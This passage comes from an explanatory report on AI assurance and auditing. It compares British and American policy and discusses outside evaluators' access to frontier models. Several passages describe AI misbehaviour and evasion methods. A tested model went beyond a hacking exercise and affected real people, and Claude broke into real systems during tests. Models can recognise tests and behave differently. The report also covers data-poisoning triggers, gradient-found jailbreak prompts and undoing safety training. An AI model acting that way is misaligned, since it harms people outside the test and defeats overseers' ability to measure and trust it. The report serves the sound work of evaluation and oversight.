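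Companies selling AI systems have an interest in a favourable assessment, and most buyers lack the skills to check for themselves. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) therefore wanted independent firms to do much of the assessment, as they do for company accounts. It thought that regulators alone would have too little capacity to keep up, and that a system built on self-assessment would not earn much trust. It also hoped that AI assurance would become a new industry, and thought it could grow in a similar way to British cyber security, where firms employed 43,000 people in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

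The roadmap sets out who needs assurance and what they owe to others:

| Who | What they need | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Clear rules and standards to work to | Responsible development, to buyers and users |
| Executive who buys or deploys the system | Evidence from the developer or seller | Compliance, to the board, users and regulators |
| Frontline user, such as a doctor | An understanding of what the system should do and whether it complies | That the system deserves trust, to the people it affects |
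| Affected person, such as a patient | Enough information to exercise their rights | Nothing |
| Assurance firm | Agreed standards, and reliable evidence from the companies | Its findings, to its customers |

Evidence is supposed to pass down this chain from the developer to the patient. CDEI recognised that it could stop near the developer, because developers and the executives who buy their tools would each prefer the other to be responsible. A developer can argue that it only made a tool, which the buyer must use properly, while the buyer can argue that the developer should have made the tool work. CDEI thought that both might be responsible and would need more guidance. It also warned that companies might give the public soothing but meaningless explanations. Patients can do little to prevent this, since they do not commission the audit.

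### Compliance and risk

CDEI wanted auditors to assess risks as well as compliance, and Mökander and colleagues later wanted the same. Compliance is easiest to check when the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company carried out an impact assessment that data protection law requires.

The law does not settle whether a particular decision was fair, so an auditor has to judge that by something else, such as an industry code, ethical guidelines or the preferences of the people who use the system. CDEI called this "post compliance" assurance and considered it particularly useful for AI, because meaningful rules are hard to write for such a complex technology. When the criteria are open to dispute, the person relying on the audit has to agree with them. For example, a hospital will get little from a verdict of "fair" if it disagrees with the auditor about what fairness means.

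Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement, suits properties people can define exactly, while impact assessments suit future harms nobody can measure yet. CDEI warned that a certificate issued without an agreed standard could create false confidence. It also pointed out that a system can pass every performance test and still be unsafe, because the tests only compare the system with its requirements. It wrote that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not from errors in coding or testing.

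### The six priorities

CDEI set six priorities: demand for assurance, a competitive market to supply it, technical standards, an assurance profession, regulation, and independent research.

CDEI put demand first because existing demand was limited and mostly concerned companies' reputations. It saw that this could lead to "ethics washing", in which a company commissions only checks that will make it look good. It wanted regulators and professional bodies to spell out the risks so that buyers would ask for evidence about all of them. The market would then need firms with different skills, because few people know enough about statistics, law and medicine to audit a medical system alone.

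CDEI agreed with the British regulators' forum quoted earlier that auditing without common standards is closer to advice. It distinguished standards for terminology, management processes, measurement, and performance. It wanted standards bodies to begin with processes and measurement, because people can agree on how to measure bias without agreeing on how much is acceptable. A performance standard would have to set that limit, and the right limit might differ between advertising and medicine.

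Regulators would still inspect some systems themselves, but their larger task would be to turn their concerns into requirements that a private auditor could check. The data protection regulator, for example, was already writing a framework for auditing AI. Relying on private auditors would let regulators concentrate on risky, contentious or novel cases.

Professional and accreditation bodies would "check the checkers". They could accredit individual auditors, particular services or whole firms. CDEI thought it too early to say which would work best. It did not expect accreditation to become compulsory everywhere, since that could keep out new firms with better methods. As a practical first step, it favoured accrediting particular services, such as certifying how companies manage AI.

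Independent researchers would look for new risks and develop better tests. CDEI based this role on cyber security, where many companies tell researchers how to report a flaw and some pay for the reports. It admitted that getting access to models and data would be a significant challenge because companies feared losing trade secrets.

CDEI expected Britain to have a thriving and effective system within five years. It did not expect the system to be foolproof, and cited the credit rating agencies that gave top marks to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The example is uncomfortable for CDEI's plan, which also relied on private firms. CDEI argued that a good system makes such failures rare but needs continued monitoring.

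### What companies said in 2022

CDEI spent the following year consulting AI developers, assurance firms and executives through ministerial meetings, interviews, a conference and a survey. It published the results in December 2022 as *Industry temperature check*. The survey covered recruitment, where the main danger is discrimination; finance, where it is fraud or cyberattack; and self-driving vehicles, where it is death or injury.

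Many participants preferred third-party checks to internal ones because outsiders are more impartial. But they worried that the quality of these services was uneven, and wanted certification or accreditation to help them pick a good one. They mentioned impact assessments more than any other method, often as a first step towards deciding what else to test.

The survey asked people to choose the three most pressing barriers in their sector. Some of the results were:

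| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Self-driving vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Not identified | High | Low |
| No way to get recognition for assurance work | Not identified | Low | High |

The gaps for recruitment may reflect the sector's smaller sample. In the interviews and meetings, people from the sector did complain of regulatory uncertainty, because no single regulator covers hiring.

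Participants at CDEI's events strongly believed that assurance gave companies a competitive edge, yet those from two of the three sectors ranked lack of demand as a high-priority barrier. This may be because participants were already interested in assurance and their customers were not. Many buyers of recruitment software, for instance, assumed that the supplier had made the necessary checks.

The finding on regulation is the hardest to reconcile with a market-led plan. Companies told CDEI that complying with present and future rules was a key reason to pay for assurance, but they also hesitated to spend money on methods that future rules might make irrelevant. A government that delays its rules to avoid burdening companies may therefore weaken the market it hopes will do the checking. In its roadmap, CDEI had given as a reason for delay that early rules might set standards too low.

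To offer immediate practical help, CDEI planned to collect case studies of good practice with techUK, a trade association for technology companies, according to *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022).

### How large the market became

In February 2024 the British government issued an introductory guide to AI assurance for companies and regulators. In November the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which by then included CDEI under a new name, published its first survey of the market, *Assuring a responsible future for AI*. According to *What is AI assurance*, a summary by the computing society BCS, the survey counted 524 firms, which employed about 12,572 people in this work and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. Of the firms, 84 specialised in AI assurance, compared with 17 in a government study the year before.

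The growth in specialist firms shows that a market can develop without a general law requiring audits. But the market total is a poor measure of how much auditing takes place. Specialists account for only about £360 million of it, and Burges Salmon's *AI assurance the UK market and government actions DSIT report*, a law firm's summary, notes that the services include consulting, advice and training. A company that trains a bank's staff to use AI responsibly, for example, may not audit anything.

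DSIT forecast that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18% a year from 2024. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that by mid-2026 the government had a new forecast of £18.8 billion for 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year from 2024. Both forecasts assume that Britain removes various barriers. The forecast nearly tripled in under two years, so it is too uncertain to support much of an argument.

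### The decision to start with people

The UK government returned to the question of quality in its September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance. It identified four challenges for the industry, namely quality, skills, access to information and keeping up with technical change. A weak auditor can undercut a careful one if customers cannot tell them apart, so the government considered three ways to show which services were good:

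- Professional certification or registration would recognise individual auditors.
- Process certification would recognise a particular way of carrying out an audit.
- Accreditation would recognise the firm that carries it out.

The British government chose to begin with individuals and leave the other two for later. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* describes this as a phased approach, in which the government first builds skills and voluntary standards and stays open to more formal schemes as the industry develops. This reverses the order CDEI suggested in 2021. Part of the reason is probably that, as CDEI also said, nobody could judge a certification scheme without agreed standards and benchmarks.

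Certifying individual auditors first is sensible while the methods are still changing, because a competent auditor can adapt. But a customer can't tell from an individual's certificate whether the auditor's employer has a conflict of interest, or whether the developer handed over the necessary evidence.

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, did begin to accredit organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such certification resembles what Mökander and colleagues call a governance audit, rather than a model audit.

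The UK government also promised a skills framework, a fund for new assurance methods, and a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession. The consortium started work in 2026 and plans to produce a voluntary code of ethics and a study of what information auditors need, among other things. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, techUK says that BCS leads on the profession, the National Physical Laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute work on measurement and innovation, and techUK itself leads an industry advisory group. TechUK also reports that investors and insurers have begun to ask for evidence of assurance, and that more buyers treat good management of AI as a contractual duty. CDEI had hoped for this trend, though techUK represents companies that would benefit from it.

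CDEI's five-year period ends in December 2026. Britain has the market it wanted, at least by number of firms, but the profession meant to make it trustworthy is still drafting its code of ethics.

### The American request for comment

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, began its inquiry in April 2023 with the *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*. It asked the public 34 questions about how to give people confidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. The questions covered testing before and after release, the conditions for certification, lessons from other industries, and whether the government should require audits or licences.

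The inquiry received more than 1,440 comments. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), attributes about 1,250 to individuals and 175 to organisations. Of the organisations, 48% were companies or trade associations, 37% were campaigning non-profits, and 15% were universities or other research bodies. An NTIA employee read every comment.

The large total is a poor measure of public support for audits, because nearly half of the individuals wrote about copyright. They objected to companies training AI on creative work without permission or payment. The organisations made most of the arguments about auditing.

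NTIA listed ten areas of broad agreement among commenters in *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), though agreement sometimes means the most common view and not necessarily a majority. Commenters generally thought that riskier systems should get more scrutiny, that scrutiny should continue after release, and that both developers and the companies that deploy their models should be accountable. They wanted rules suited to each industry, and many also wanted a central body with technical expertise. They complained that evaluators lacked access, data, computing power and common standards, and that there were too few qualified people.

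The organisations disagreed about several other things:

- Whether audits should be compulsory. The trade union federation AFL-CIO wanted compulsory audits, and Anthropic wanted compulsory adversarial testing before release. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups preferred voluntary measures. The accounting firm PwC suggested that companies should have to disclose any outside assurance or explain that nobody had done any.
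- Whether internal checks were enough. The software industry group BSA wanted compulsory impact assessments by the companies themselves. It argued that making these public would encourage companies to look less thoroughly.
- Whether to license the most capable models. OpenAI and Microsoft supported some form of licensing. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, warned that it would protect large companies from new competitors.

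The two sides sometimes overlapped. OpenAI, for example, favoured voluntary commitments on testing before release but supported licences for future models more capable than any shown to be safe.

Some critics of the industry were also wary of audits. AI Now, whose objections are described above, joined Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center in arguing that companies should have to prove their products were not harmful.

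### From information to consequences

The NTIA report, published in March 2024, describes accountability as a chain with three links. The first is information, including documents, public disclosures and access to the system. The second is independent evaluation, such as an audit or red-teaming, which depends on that information. The third is a consequence, which may come from a regulator, a court or customers who switch to a competitor.

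Goodman gives the example of an employer that uses AI in hiring and may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its applicants. If the developer discloses that they do not, an evaluator can test the system on suitable applicants and find that it rejects qualified older people too often. If the employer keeps using the system anyway, a regulator or a rejected applicant can use the evidence in a discrimination case. The evaluator might not have known what to test without the disclosure, and the employer could have ignored the result if there were no discrimination law.

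This is why NTIA did not treat audits as a complete remedy. The auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues had a similar complaint, since most had seen companies ignore their recommendations. The British roadmap relies more on the hope that customers and regulators will act on good information.

NTIA also wanted developers and deployers to carry the burden of proof. It said an audit should at least check whether a system does what its maker claims, and should also apply criteria that don't depend on those claims, such as data quality, risk control, and how well the company informs the people affected. Without such criteria, a company could pass by claiming very little.

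### The eight recommendations

| Group | What NTIA wanted the federal government to do |
|---|---|
| Guidance | 1. Work with others on guidelines for audits and auditors |
| | 2. Improve standard disclosures, for instance through "nutrition labels" for AI |
| | 3. Clarify who is legally liable when AI causes harm |
| Support | 4. Pay for people and tools, including test data, computing power and federal experts |
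| | 5. Fund research on testing, secure access for evaluators, and ways to trace AI-generated content |
| Requirements | 6. Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems where necessary |
| | 7. Build central expertise to deal with risks that cross industries |
| | 8. Require government suppliers and grant holders to follow sound practices |

The central body proposed in the seventh recommendation could keep national registers of high-risk systems, harmful incidents and completed audits. Raji and colleagues had proposed something similar for incidents and audits. The eighth recommendation is to use the government's purchasing power, since a company that changes its practices to win a federal contract may keep the changes for other customers.

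The sixth recommendation attracted the most attention. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) quotes NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, telling reporters that the government should require independent audits. According to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024), the audits would cover high-risk systems that directly affect people's rights or safety, and Davidson said that the meaning of "high risk" would vary by sector.

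The written recommendation is more cautious than the headlines. Agencies would require evaluations "as needed", using existing or new powers. Some systems would be evaluated both before release and at intervals afterwards. NTIA conceded that there might be too few auditors at first to cover every high-risk system, so some requirements might have to wait. But it expected the requirements to encourage more people to enter the field. This would directly address the weak demand CDEI found in Britain, although requiring audits before competent auditors are available can also create demand for bad ones.

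### The objection about engineers and auditors

Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, objected on the day the report came out. In a statement published in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she argued that America should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt as the technology changes.

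The Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a startup with ten employees might have to give up an engineer to pay for it. Anthropic told NTIA that red-teaming talent was concentrated inside private laboratories, so a rapid expansion of outside testing would probably have to draw some people away from them.

NTIA had already answered part of this objection. It confined the requirement to high-risk systems and collected several ways to reduce the cost of audits. Auditors could share standards, build on checks that companies already make, and query the data for specific answers instead of obtaining all of it. The government or industry associations could help small firms comply. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, argued that audits cost little compared with developing a system or with its effects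 on society.

Omaar's argument is strongest against a broad requirement that would include low-risk products. If a system decides who gets medical treatment, the harm from an unsuitable product can outweigh the cost of an audit, and much of that harm falls on people who had no part in choosing it. Voluntary frameworks do adapt more quickly, but a company can also drop any part it dislikes.

### Where the two governments differed

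| | British inquiry and its successors | American inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for audits | Mainly customers, reputation and existing regulation | The same, plus legal requirements for some high-risk systems and conditions in federal contracts |
| Standards | Begin with management and measurement; leave acceptable limits to each setting | Develop common standards; until then, auditors disclose their methods |
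| Public money | Guidance, coordination and an innovation fund | Test data, computing power, research, prizes and federal evaluators |
| Foundation models | Absent from the 2021 roadmap | Central expertise and possible certification before release |

Both governments wanted private auditors as well as public regulators, and both thought the existing auditors were too few and not good enough. They disagreed mainly about whether companies would ask for audits without being required to. The British evidence partly supports each side. The number of specialist firms grew quickly under a voluntary system, but in 2022 companies said regulation was one of their main reasons to pay for assurance.

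NTIA paid more attention to who writes standards. Standards bodies often take about three years to produce a standard, and many charge for copies. NTIA found AI standards priced between $74 and $223 each. Civil society groups worried that industry would dominate the process, so NTIA wanted the government to help consumers, workers and other affected people take part. CDEI also wanted a range of expertise, because a standard for fairness involves social judgements as well as technical ones.

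The two inquiries also considered different technology. CDEI published its roadmap almost a year before ChatGPT came out. It recognised that a product might pass through several companies, but did not consider that one model might underlie thousands of products. NTIA did, and argued that agencies that are each responsible for one industry would struggle to deal with such a model on their own. It did not endorse licences for foundation models, but recommended further consideration of pre-release certification. It left models with openly available weights to a separate inquiry.

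### After January 2025

NTIA could recommend requirements but not impose them. Some of its proposals built on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had directed the standards agency NIST to develop guidance on testing AI. The order also required developers of certain highly capable models to give the government information about them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and days later ordered a new plan aimed at American dominance in AI.

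That plan, published in July 2025, kept some of the work NTIA had wanted the government to support. It called for federal guidance on evaluating AI and for shared computing power and data for researchers. The US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had asked Congress to fund, continued under a new name, CAISI. But the plan left out NTIA's recommendation that agencies require independent audits of high-risk systems, and it treated regulation chiefly as an obstacle to development, much as Omaar had.

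## How much access outside evaluators need

Both inquiries heard that evaluators struggled to get access to models and data. A law that required "access" without specifying what kind would not solve this, because a developer could comply by letting an evaluator type questions into a web page. People who agree that outsiders should test language models still disagree about how much more access evaluators need and how much developers can safely give them.

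*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits and drawbacks of giving evaluators more access. An evaluator with more access is less likely to miss a dangerous ability. They are also less likely to exaggerate one, because they have more context and more chances to repeat a test that went wrong. But an evaluator who learns how to get round a safety filter could leak the method, and a malicious one could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Developers have to spend staff time arranging and managing the access.

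Charnock and colleagues think developers can deal with most of these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of what each evaluator opened. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, also recommends time limits on access and includes a matrix that matches kinds of access to their risks. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. The comparison is fair, but a developer needs employees anyway, so each evaluator still adds some risk.

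### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied what access researchers used and wanted. They collected 66 papers on AI safety, starting with work that five AI companies and research groups had published since 2020 and adding papers that cited it. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

In these papers, researchers at private firms and universities used different kinds of access to models. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built. Of the 18 from universities, ten used only open models and five used only an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, relied on an API alone.

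The two sources together suggest the following needs:

- Researchers in every field needed to send a model many prompts automatically. This was enough for much of the evaluation work of the time, although a university could find it expensive to run enough prompts for reliable statistics.
- Almost three quarters of the papers on alignment, meaning research on making models behave as people want, involved fine-tuning. Some evaluators wanted it too, because a model may show certain abilities only after further training.
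- Researchers wanted families of related models, for example a base model and the versions fine-tuned from it. One published study left out a comparison between GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT because its authors could not tell whether fine-tuning was the only difference.
- They wanted older versions to stay available after a new release, so that others could repeat their experiments.
- Interpretability researchers needed to see and change weights and activations.
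- Eight of the 12 interviewees complained about missing information. One researcher had explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that the developer had trained it on human feedback, and learned after publication that it had not.

Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took on. One wanted to study how models keep track of variables, such as when a user says "x" will stand for a certain word. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time did it too poorly to be worth studying. Open models have since come much closer to the best closed ones, so fewer projects should fail for this reason. But the forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what a developer's staff can use and what outsiders can use may widen.

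Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a research API, a separate interface with more functions than the commercial one. It would offer fine-tuning, families of models, stable versions, details of how the developer trained each model, and the probabilities of each model's outputs. More trusted researchers would get more sensitive access. A year later, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) made similar recommendations, including stable versions and an access programme run by an independent intermediary.

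Bucknall and Trager left weights and activations out of their list because both are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. One interviewee doubted that any interpretability method was ready to support confident claims about safety. But most of the interviewees were researchers, who can choose another project if they lack access, whereas an auditor who drops a question for that reason leaves the audit's conclusions incomplete.

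### Why outputs may not be enough

In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated and argue nearly the opposite.

The basic objection to audits that rely only on querying a language model is that it can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. An auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on that guess. Asking the model to explain its answers does not help much, because the explanations often don't match how it reached them.

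Casper and colleagues describe what deeper access would add:

- With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them.
- With activations, an auditor can skip the prompt and alter the model's internal state directly. Some faults are easier to find this way. In models that process images, resistance to such attacks has been a good sign of resistance to ordinary ones.
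- With fine-tuning, an auditor can check whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only hid it. Researchers have undone the safety training of large models almost completely with a small number of examples.
- With separate access to each component, an auditor can tell whether the model itself refused a request or a filter blocked it. This matters if someone may later find a way round the filter.
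- With the developer's code, an auditor can avoid weeks or months of work on settings the developer has already found. With the training data, an auditor can trace a fault to its source. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful material and child abuse content that others had overlooked.

Researchers found some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an open model to calculate prompts, which then also worked on the closed models. Casper and colleagues cite this as evidence for the strength of white-box methods. It also shows that outsiders can sometimes get part of the benefit without special access, though they cannot count on an attack transferring.

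The evidence for white-box testing comes mostly from open models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model. Nobody had measured how many more faults outsiders would find in a closed model if they had white-box access, though there is no obvious reason why gradients would be less useful on one.

### The case for starting with outputs

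Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They reach this conclusion by asking what an auditor could learn from other kinds of access alone. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights could also inspect every part.

An auditor who sees only the training data can find warning signs, such as a group of people who hardly appear in it. But developers can train many different models on the same data, and some will be fairer or more accurate than others. An auditor who sees only the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights, has the same problem. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed began giving emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which spread more emotional content. An auditor who saw this rule could have asked Facebook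 to justify it, but would have needed the trained model to find out exactly what the finished system would do.

Cen and Alur also see practical advantages in testing outputs:

- The developer reveals little about its technology or data.
- The auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, including before release.
- The same test works on models with different designs, so auditors can standardise it and compare the results.
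- The tests cost less to run than deeper inspections, so an auditor can repeat them often.

Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot tell from outputs what a developer intended, whether it followed good practice, or how to correct a fault. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. Both groups would give auditors more than black-box access when a question requires it, but Cen and Alur think full access to everything is often unnecessary.

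Audits that use only a model's outputs are most convincing on questions about rates. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, requires auditors to compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, which they can calculate from outputs. It is harder to see how outputs could settle whether any user, with any prompt or further training, could get a model to help make a weapon.

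Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much access is enough by treating the audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Presuming that a model complies with the rules gives the developer a reason to disclose as little as possible, because missing evidence helps the developer. If the auditor instead presumes that the model does not comply, the developer has to provide enough evidence to change the auditor's mind.

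### How much a clean result proves

The stricter presumption can require a lot of testing. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who runs 500 tests will probably miss the fault. Each test has a 99.9% chance of coming back clean, so the chance that all 500 do is 0.999^500, or about 61%.

Suppose the evaluator presumes that the failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000 and wants to reject this with 95% confidence. The evaluator needs 2,995 tests, or about 3,000, without a single failure, because a clean run that long would happen less than 5% of the time if the presumption were true. For rare faults, dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at this confidence level. After 30,000 clean tests, the evaluator could put the rate below 1 in 10,000.

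A rate just below 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. A service that received a million similar requests a day could give dangerous advice almost 1,000 times a day.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. Asking the same question in 3,000 slightly different ways does not count as 3,000 independent tests. The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises every dangerous answer and that the model behaves the same way during the tests as in normal use.

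Access to the model's probabilities can sometimes save a lot of this work. Suppose a prompt calls for a yes or no answer, and "yes" would be dangerous. An evaluator who sees only the answers may have to run the prompt thousands of times before a "yes" appears. If the evaluator can see the probabilities, one query is enough to show that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.001. This is easiest with short answers, and it reveals nothing about prompts the evaluator did not try.

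Neither method works well against a rare trigger. Suppose somebody has tampered with the training data so that the model gives dangerous advice whenever a prompt contains a particular ten-letter string. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so 3,000 ordinary tests, or even three million, will almost certainly miss the trigger. The calculation still holds for ordinary users, who will hardly ever type the string by accident, but an attacker who knows it can get the advice every time. Methods of bypassing safeguards create a similar problem, because attackers look for a prompt that works and then keep using it.

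Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. White-box methods offer no guarantee either, since nobody yet fully understands the computations inside a large model. But they let an evaluator search for a hidden trigger without having to guess its text, and Casper and colleagues expect attacks on a model's activations to help find such triggers.

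### Deeper access without handing over the model

A research API could let evaluators study a model's internal workings without copying it, but its designers would have to choose its functions carefully. Casper and colleagues explain that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little of value, but certain calculations combining weights with activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Bucknall and Trager also warn that someone with extensive access to activations could work out the approximate weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for raising and settling developers' objections to particular requests.

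Another method is to send the evaluator's program to the model. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has proposed that the developer first give the evaluator imitation versions of the model and its data. The evaluator uses these to write and debug the program, then submits it to run on the real model and data. This solves a practical problem with Shevlane's similar suggestion, since it is hard to write a program for a system you have never seen. The evaluator still has to trust the developer to run the program properly.

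A secure enclave could reduce the need for that trust. It is a protected area of a computer that hides data and programs even from the computer's owner, and it can produce evidence of which program ran. The developer could put the model inside and the evaluator could add the test, without either seeing what the other supplied. A zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, could also show that a score came from a particular model.

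These tools are not yet practical for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues write that the tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate, and that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. By the time of their paper, outsiders had not tried white-box testing on a closed model, so no one had shown that the tools could support it.

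A simpler solution is for evaluators to work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site evaluators could work more flexibly than through an API, but they would have to travel, and the developer would still depend partly on their discretion.

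In the closest thing to a trial of deeper access, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, several versions of their safety filters. They also shared details of the filters' design, the scores the filters gave to particular texts, and a list of known weaknesses. This helped the institutes look for new weaknesses more accurately than they could have from the models' answers alone.

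Apart from leaks, there is a danger that the model will act outside the test. In 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 attempts the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

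UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. Evaluators still need to test models that lack safeguards, but the incident suggests they should first have to show that their own security is good enough.

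### What evaluators receive, and for how long

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not say exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make it more precise. Unlike the seven-level scale that Mökander and colleagues used, theirs considers access to the model, information about it, and time separately. (The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are different again, since they grade how much confidence an audit can give.)

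| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access before release, including to versions without safety training or filters, versions from partway through training, and the model's written reasoning | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities behind answers, and the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, statements about internal test results, and how the safeguards work | Also the developer's test methods and the settings for the model's tools | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts |
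| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and models that pose little risk | Large gains in capability | Exceptional gains, or a release that depends on the result |

Even Level 1 gives evaluators much more access than an ordinary customer gets. Charnock and colleagues believe the European code requires at least Level 1, though they admit that others may read the code differently. They think developers could already provide Level 2, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain.

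Evaluators have usually had much less time than any of these levels allows. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. As of January 2026, no leading developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues took these figures from public documents, so they may have missed private arrangements that gave evaluators more time.

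In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and look for obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design a new test or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. Extra information is also less useful when the evaluator has no time to read it. Deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, since an evaluator who sees the model's output probabilities needs fewer samples. But a hidden trigger is hard to find through prompts alone, however long the evaluation lasts.

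More time should be one of the easier things for a developer to grant, because it does not require revealing anything new about the model. It mainly requires staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, in which case the evaluators will have tested a version nobody will use. A short second round of tests on the final version would catch some of these changes.

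Information is harder to negotiate. OpenAI once assured METR that the company's own results did not contradict METR's findings, but did not show METR those results. The assurance was better than nothing, but METR could not check it. Preparing to share more can be useful even before outsiders read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three incidents. Later, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

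### When the model can tell it is being tested

More access and time will not help much if the evaluator sees unusually good behaviour. People who know that an inspection is coming can prepare for it. Toffolutti, McKee and Stuckler (2017), in *Evidence Points To 'Gaming' At Hospitals*, used data from 205 English hospitals between 2011 and 2014 and found evidence that hospitals seemed cleaner around the time of inspections. The University of Oxford's *Questions raised about cleanliness in English hospitals and so-called spot checks* adds that hospitals appeared to prepare for inspections with considerable resources that they arguably should have used to stay clean all the time.

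A developer can prepare a language model for a test in a similar way, but the model may also recognise the test on its own. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

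This is a serious problem for Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are certain to match how a system behaves in practice. It also strengthens the case for deeper access, because Anthropic obtained the 43% figure with tools that examine the model's internal workings, and an outsider who saw only the answers could not have measured it. Watching what a model does and writes may also become less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

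Cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often the model's awareness of being tested affected a choice but offered little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. Outside evaluators who could alter the model's activations might be able to find out. Bucknall and Trager describe a common technique in which researchers suppress part of a model and observe what changes. If evaluators could suppress the part that represents being tested, they could rerun the test and see whether the model behaved worse.

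## Who should choose and pay the auditor

Even an auditor with good access has a reason to write a lenient report if the developer can hire someone else next time. Mökander and colleagues wanted auditors to work with the developer, which holds most of the evidence, while Raji and colleagues wanted auditors whom the developer could not choose, pay or direct.

### Cooperation without control

These views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can open its records to an auditor it neither chose nor paid. American nursing homes do this when state inspectors read clinical records and interview people.

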